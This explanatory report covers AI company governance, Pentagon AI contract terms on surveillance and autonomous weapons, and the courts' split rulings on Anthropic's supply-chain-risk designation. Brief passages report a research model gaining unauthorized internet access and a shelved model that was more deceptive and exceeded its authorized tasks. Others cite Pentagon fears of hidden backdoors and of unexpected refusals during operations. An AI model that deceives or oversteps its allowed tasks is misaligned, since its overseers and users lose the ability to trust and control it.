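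Outsiders would find the trust agreement very hard to enforce. Sharma reports that shareholders who want to sue must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power, excluding the trustees' and founders' special shares. They must have held it for a year before suing and must keep it until the case ends. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for the company. If the shares that count made up half of that value, a tenth of them would cost about $75 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but they are already part of the arrangement.

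Anthropic deliberately insulates its management from shareholders. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warns investors they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. KSL adds that, because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq does not require the company to have an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which receives advance notice of new trustees. Investors could not force management to keep its two bans, or to drop them to win back the Pentagon's business.

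### Who can change the rules at OpenAI

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, reports that the foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its sitting directors normally choose their successors. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee themselves.

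Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous abilities, an internal group studies each model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, require changes to safety procedures, and stop a release, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. This power is more direct than what Anthropic's trust normally has. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the business.

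These powers appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, which gives the attorney general a written basis for objecting if OpenAI abandons them. Members of the public have no such basis and would probably struggle to know when to complain. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little.

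A board's formal power can fail in practice, as it did at OpenAI. The board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned within four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. The case still matters for safety decisions because a board that ordered an unpopular halt would depend on the same employees and investors.

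Google is an ordinary business corporation, with neither a trust nor a controlling nonprofit. Its AI principles are company policies that management can change.

### How rules on military use have loosened

Google's policy has changed the most. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of employees protested. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

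Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools. OpenAI has since accepted the Pentagon's broad terms.

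Google's employees could make the company leave Project Maven, but they had no legal right to hold it to the principles it adopted afterward. Anthropic has given its staff a class of stock that can vote only on limited matters. The court record shows that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during its talks with the Pentagon. According to Michael, the company also suggested that officials could call it to request an exception to one of the two that remained.

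Competition may explain some of this erosion. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, build a small mathematical model of organizations that choose how much military work to refuse. Each picks a level of restraint r, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If the average restraint of its competitors is r̄, its payoff is

U = β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

Here β is the gain from taking work that competitors turn down, γ is the benefit to its reputation from restraint, and κ is the cost of restraint. The payoff is highest at

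r = (γ − βr̄) / 2κ

or at zero if that figure is negative. If every organization reasons in the same way, they all settle at

r = γ / (2κ + β)

With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), the result is 0.15, or 15 percent of full restraint. If all of an organization's competitors refused military work completely, the formula would give a negative number. The organization would then do best to refuse none, because more refusals by others leave more business for those that accept.

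Sahoo and colleagues chose these values rather than measuring them, so the 15 percent is only an illustration. Their model also leaves out retaliation by the customer, such as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which harms a company more than losing a contract to a competitor. Anthropic still kept its two bans, which suggests that reputation or conviction can count for more than the default values allow.

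### When a company stopped itself

OpenAI halted its own work several times in 2026. According to Axios, it announced in August a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

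OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

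These decisions are good evidence that internal rules can delay a frontier company, even in close competition. They are weaker evidence about disputes over use. In each case OpenAI doubted its own system, and it also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. No large customer was demanding the shelved model for a purpose that OpenAI prohibited. Anthropic faced such a demand in February, and its restrictions survived because its executives accepted the loss of government business.

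Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, a company should work out whether it could afford to delay it by 90 days. Anthropic probably could, since it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. Investors would still see slower growth, but the founders' votes and the trust's four seats would protect the directors from removal over it. It is less clear whether management wants to use that freedom. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models on its own, and that it wants any such limit to apply to the whole industry.

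## How military contracts decide what AI may be used for

Anthropic's two bans applied to the Pentagon only as contract terms, so the Pentagon could try to remove them by negotiating a new contract. It tried from the fall of 2025 until the end of February 2026. The lawsuit that followed made many of the emails and declarations public, so outsiders know far more about this failed negotiation than about the agreements other companies signed.

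### From the first agreement to the refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's bans on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare had not yet led to a dispute. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, with both bans in force.

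The disagreement began over GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* dates its launch to December 2025. In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors have Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December 4, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon.

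Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then turned the demand into general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The Pentagon was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also told officials to put the newest models into service within 30 days of their public release. This gives suppliers some leverage, because the Pentagon has to keep going back to the few companies that make such models.

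After January 9, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a department-wide rule. The two sides were also arguing in public by then. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for a hard line against abuses of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Michael later accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity.

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." But he also said that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might compel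 it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put national defense orders first. On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### What each side argued

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It objected to autonomous weapons because it believed, based on its training and testing, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote to Michael on January 15 that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and where they fail, "not second-guessing" the military's operational expertise.

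Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. The company argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address." It added that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Only a change in the law could fully answer the objection to surveillance, whereas better engineering could eventually answer the one to weapons. Neither could answer Anthropic's further argument that giving up the limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders had created it.

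According to GovConWire, the Pentagon replied that it would not use AI for either purpose and followed all legal requirements, so Anthropic should allow every lawful use. The Pentagon's more serious objection was that a company should not control the US military's rules and policies, a view that *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes from Michael.

Michael's main example came from the December 4 meeting. He said in a declaration to the court that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would "have to call Anthropic in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. The Pentagon had described this in an earlier memo as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain." The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

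Both descriptions could fit the same offer. A ban with exceptions is more permissive than a ban without them, so Anthropic could reasonably see the offer as a concession. But an officer who needed the exception during an attack would have to wait for a private company to respond. The Pentagon's objection is strong in that case but much weaker for surveillance, where an agency rarely has to decide within minutes.

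The Pentagon's claim that it had no plans for either use does less to support its position. A department that never intends to do something loses little by promising not to do it, unless it expects to change its mind or objects to the promise on principle. The Pentagon did not object to every written limit, since it accepted some from OpenAI on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

### What the other companies accepted

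OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes several clauses of the company's contract, which allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes." The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The first published version also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this limit to a list of existing laws and orders.

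Critics objected that these words left room for surveillance that is already legal. The Intercept (2026) reported that Sam Altman responded by negotiating stricter terms within days. The clauses OpenAI added on March 2 prohibit intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals," including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, conceded that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered."

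OpenAI also kept technical control that Anthropic did not have. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside government staff. OpenAI argues that cloud-only use rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on the weapon. That is probably right for a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio link, but a model in a data center could still pick targets for weapons that stay connected. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business, told Anthropic's employees that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater."

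Much less is known about the other two contracts. Google's is classified, and the public has seen only the few phrases that reporters obtained in the spring. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to put xAI's model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified military networks. Fortune listed xAI among the companies with terms similar to Google's, but xAI's clauses do not appear to be public.

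| | Anthropic (its terms before the dispute) | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that its policy allows | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reportedly similar to Google's |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Company states its opposition to mass surveillance but has no veto | Unknown |
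| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Company states its opposition to weapons without appropriate human oversight but has no veto | Unknown |
| Company's means of checking | None | Its own safety software and cleared staff | Unclear | Unknown |
| What is public | Court's description of the terms | Selected clauses | A few reported phrases | Almost nothing |

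OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. It does have better means of enforcement, but Anthropic's rules were firmer because they did not depend on what the law or Pentagon policy required. OpenAI's agreement protects people better only if the company is willing to block a request from a very large customer, and there is no public record that it has done so under this contract.

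### Attempts to make "any lawful use" a standard term

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the standard clause that Hegseth ordered. After the January memorandum, a law firm's note on LexBlog described the wording as "not yet publicly released", and the July deadline has since passed. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department sent out template contract language on October 20, but that language covers the truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" of models. Pentagon contracts can still contain an "any lawful use" clause, as the agreements with OpenAI and Google do.

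The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to go further and then retreated. GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March 2026, would have required contractors to give the government an irrevocable license to use their AI for any lawful government purpose. The license would have lasted as long as the contract, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The draft would also have barred contractors from refusing to produce an answer because of their own discretionary policies, but it would not have required them to retrain their models. It would therefore have overridden usage policies and probably filtering software, but not refusals that came from training.

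GSA removed both provisions in June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the revised license covered only the purposes set out in each contract and only commercially available features. GSA issued a final clause at the end of September, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). It used a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that officials can apply before the formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, and the formal process, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Will's account of the final text does not mention either of the March provisions returning.

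The final clause still gives the government considerable power over suppliers. The clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to keep their models accurate and objective, and must report within seven days any change that materially weakens safety guardrails. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the final version was better balanced than the early drafts, but told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that officials could still read the objectivity requirement broadly enough to "force the hand of a vendor."

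### What "lawful" permits

A contract that allows all lawful uses restricts the military only as much as the law does. US law places few limits on autonomous weapons, and no statute bans them outright. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy. OpenAI's contract cites the version dated January 25, 2023.

That version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but nobody has to approve each strike. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Developers must test weapons rigorously in realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt from this approval, including supervised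 systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. If the Pentagon has approved a weapon under the directive and decided that no operator needs to confirm its targets, the limit may not apply. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's standards even if its policies change. This is plausible for the testing requirements, because that clause gives the directive's date, but the wording on human control has no date. Hegseth's January memorandum ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is one of these, though it is unclear whether the board may waive rules on weapons.

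The law on personal data has a different gap. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The government had compelled the company to hand over the records in that case, and the Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker without a warrant. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant.

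Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that agencies can legally buy very large amounts of data about Americans, and that using AI to analyze it could amount to mass surveillance "in effect." Intelligence agencies have internal rules for handling information about Americans, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can rewrite them.

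OpenAI reports that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. This does not necessarily contradict Jain, because an agency's lawyers may count intercepting calls or following people as "surveillance", but not analyzing records that anyone can buy. Two officials could sincerely promise to avoid illegal surveillance, and one could still approve a purchase of records that the other would forbid.

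### An example: location records on a million residents

Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for the phones of a million residents of an American city. With a reading every 15 minutes, that is about 35 billion readings. Ordinary software can work out where each phone is at night. The agency then asks an AI model to combine the records with names, property registers and social media posts, and to write a short profile of every resident, including their workplace, place of worship, doctor and regular companions.

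An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of about a million profiles would need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. The cost of labor once made such projects impractical, even where the law allowed them. An AI system can work on many profiles at once, which removes most of that obstacle even if the law stays the same.

Under Anthropic's terms, the request would almost certainly count as mass surveillance of Americans, even if the purchase was legal. A request for traffic counts from the same records, without identifying anyone, probably would not count. Unless the model refused the surveillance request, Anthropic would learn of the breach only if somebody reported it.

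Whether OpenAI's terms would allow the profiling depends on which version applies. The agency could have made a good case under the February 28 version by arguing that records on open sale were not private information and that existing law allowed their analysis. The March 2 clauses deal with bought data directly, so profiling every resident would seem to break them. The agency's best remaining argument would rest on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate." It could say that it was looking for a few foreign agents and had to process everyone else's records to find them. If OpenAI's software detected the request, the company would have to decide whether to accept that explanation.

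Google has said it opposes domestic mass surveillance, which would be a reason to refuse the request. But if the agency's lawyers approved the purchase and the analysis, Google would have little basis in its contract for stopping them. The same is probably true of xAI.

The permitted uses also depend on which agency buys the model. The National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's models under this agreement, but the published limits bind only the Pentagon. An immigration or police agency that bought the same model through GSA would have a separate contract. What it could do with the model would depend on the purposes written into that contract and any company terms that did not conflict with GSA's clause.

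### What a contract cannot do

OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms, but doing so may be difficult. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that contracts under the ordinary federal and defense purchasing rules include a disputes clause. A government contracting officer makes the first decision on a claim, and the company must "proceed diligently" with the work while it appeals. Trope concludes that if these rules covered Google's contract for Project Maven, Google had no right to stop work when its employees protested. Stopping would also have damaged the performance record that officials consult before awarding new contracts.

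Some agreements for new defense technology fall outside those rules, and the public does not know which rules govern the classified AI contracts. Where the disputes clause applies, the customer makes the first decision about whether its own conduct broke the contract. If the agency in the example began profiling residents, OpenAI might have to keep supplying the model for months or years while it argued that the work was forbidden. During that time, the company's control of its own safety software would matter more than its right to sue, but if it blocked requests, the government could claim that it had failed to perform the contract.

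A contract with one supplier also cannot prevent the same use elsewhere. If that supplier refuses to profile the residents, the agency can take the same records to a supplier with looser terms or use an open-weight model, so the refusal does not protect the residents.

Contract terms can change quickly, in either direction. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions when the Pentagon asked. OpenAI strengthened its limits on surveillance within three days, under public pressure. Critics could apply that pressure only because OpenAI had published the clauses. Google and xAI have not published theirs. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that layers of secrecy would severely hinder attempts to understand what military AI does in war. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that a court decision in the Pentagon's favor could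 also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with it.

The residents in the example have almost no way to enforce these terms. They did not sign the contract, and courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right. A constitutional claim against the agency would also be difficult, because a resident would have to show that the agency held and used their records, and the evidence would probably be classified. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups to a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their own communications.

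## How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and why two courts disagreed

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products. By the following Wednesday, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco, where it won in August, and Washington, where it lost in September.

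### Three actions in six days

In a Truth Social post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime.

Many agencies complied within hours or days, according to internal messages that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in its August order. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. A State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The federal housing finance regulator, which has no military role, also stopped using Claude.

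A little over an hour after the president's post, Hegseth went further, announcing on X that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic," effective immediately. Taken literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from paying for Claude to answer its customers' emails. Hegseth also directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and called the decision final.

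The formal designations are dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice of them on March 4. They were much narrower than Hegseth's post. They kept Anthropic out of Pentagon computer systems, whether it sold to the department directly or through another company, but did not prohibit defense contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. A day or two later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into its contracts with defense companies.

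### The Michael memorandum

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the Pentagon's four pages of reasons on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael described a risk that rose first when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when, by his account, it asked for an approval role in military operations. He wrote that the risk rose further when Anthropic used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner" in the press, and finally when its leaders questioned, during active operations, a use of Claude that its existing terms allowed.

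Michael also wrote that he feared Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, or hide biases and backdoors in a model that the Pentagon cannot inspect. The fear of interference during an operation was the weakest part of the memorandum, because Anthropic cannot access a copy of Claude Gov after delivering it. Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on March 17, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future versions of the model.

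### Two statutes with the same label

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation from 2010, after concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
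| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Notice to the company | None required before exclusion | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems and parts bought for them | Most information technology that the agency buys, including cloud services |
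| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

A company has 60 days from the notice to challenge a § 4713 exclusion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, according to Lawfare. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

Neither statute authorizes the Pentagon to forbid all trade with a company or to exclude it from the rest of the government. Both let an agency skip the slower procedure for suspending or debarring a contractor, which normally lets the company answer the charge. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the § 3252 designation unprecedented, so the courts had little guidance on whether a dispute over contract terms could count as a supply chain risk.

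### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Judge Rita Lin heard the San Francisco case, which covered the president's order, the ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation. She suspended all three on March 26. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides agreed on the important facts.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." She also relied on the timing of the punishment,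 which came the day after Amodei's public statement.

The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking publicly or for refusing its demands, because Amodei's statement did both and the punishment came on the day of the Pentagon's deadline. Michael's memorandum is much stronger evidence that Anthropic was punished for speaking publicly, because he cited the company's statements to the press as a reason for treating it as a risk.

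The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found this hard to reconcile with its other arguments. For two years the Pentagon had used Claude with both bans in force and given Anthropic high security clearances. The government's lawyers also told her their real concern was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract said. If so, the danger would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms on February 27, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if it did.

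Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this latitude did not apply, because a dissatisfied customer does not forbid others to trade with the supplier. She added that Anthropic would win even under the looser standard. At oral argument she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

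On due process, Lin asked whether the government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away a legal right, here the right to compete for federal work. It had done both without a hearing. She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company." That court held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before applying such a label, unless there is a particular reason for urgency. Anthropic learned the grounds for its designation only after it sued. At a hearing, the company could have explained that it had no backdoor into Claude Gov. The government also could not plausibly claim a need for secrecy, because it had filed its whole record in public.

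The statutory claims were the easiest for Anthropic. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, but it never withdrew the order. Lin read § 3252, the statute behind the designation, as aimed at covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them by email for months. She reasoned that if stubbornness over a contract could make a supplier an "adversary," the word would no longer limit the statute's reach.

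The Pentagon also failed to follow its own procedure. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. He sent congressional committees six identical letters, which omitted the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. Pentagon rules also call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk a company poses, but Michael, who had failed to get Anthropic's agreement, wrote the assessment instead.

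Lin's last main finding was that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious," which in law means it lacked a genuine, reasoned basis. She compared the Pentagon's stated fear with its behavior. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national defense. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

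Anthropic lost entirely on its claim that the president had no power, whatever his reasons, to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had cited procurement laws only in passing, and that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could issue the same order for a reason other than retaliation. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no part or, on one claim, had taken only temporary steps.

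Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and the ban on contractors set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the agencies that had carried out the president's order. The Pentagon could still stop dealing with Anthropic by ordinary, lawful means.

### The government's case at its strongest

The government's position is stronger than the record before Lin suggests. Nobody can list in advance everything a large AI model will refuse to do. Its developer decides how to train it, and the customer cannot read the trained model the way an engineer reads ordinary code. If the developer has also said publicly that the model should not do certain military work, a commander has reason to wonder whether the model's training reflects that view. The commander could have this concern even if Anthropic meant no harm, and might find out only when the model refuses, possibly during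 an attack.

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on May 19, two of the three judges found this persuasive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box."

The government could also cite the refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Anthropic executive's question about an operation, and the suggestion that officials phone for exceptions to the bans. Each incident is small, but a department at war may reasonably not want to wait for a large one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its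 technology." The government added that ending its own purchases would not be enough to solve the problem, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell.

Some of this evidence is weak. The refused prompts involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. The government offered Lin no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests of each new version would miss a flaw if Anthropic planted one. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The argument about trust remains. Tests cover only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used, so the customer has to rely on the supplier's good faith for the rest, and the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic to act in good faith.

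### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The Washington case concerned only the § 4713 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. In its order, quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs, in which outsiders offer a court their views, supported Anthropic, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argued that the designation would destabilize markets and ignored the plain meaning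 of § 4713. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote the brief for the government. The imbalance shows how many industries and professions the designation alarmed, but the number of briefs on each side does not decide a case. People outside the contract could be heard only through these briefs, and the court did not have to answer them.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude, by the department or its contractors, posed a risk the statute covers.

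The result depended on two verbs in Section 4713, which covers, among other things, the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas read the verbs neutrally. To manipulate can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and to deny can mean to decline to grant something. The majority asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length and was published by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic. On this reading, a company that trains a model and restricts its use by contract can pose a supply chain risk even if it acts openly and means well.

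Katsas also accepted the military's concern. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic cannot switch off a delivered copy of Claude Gov, so the concern applies only if the model itself refuses. The two contractual bans do not cause such refusals, although the same beliefs about safety might influence both the contract and the model's training.

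The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of what the company had said. The majority also found no due process violation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, dissented. According to CCIA, her dissent was entirely about the meaning of the statute. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means," whereas Anthropic had deceived nobody. The summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of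 War* wrongly suggests that she thought the company fit the definition.

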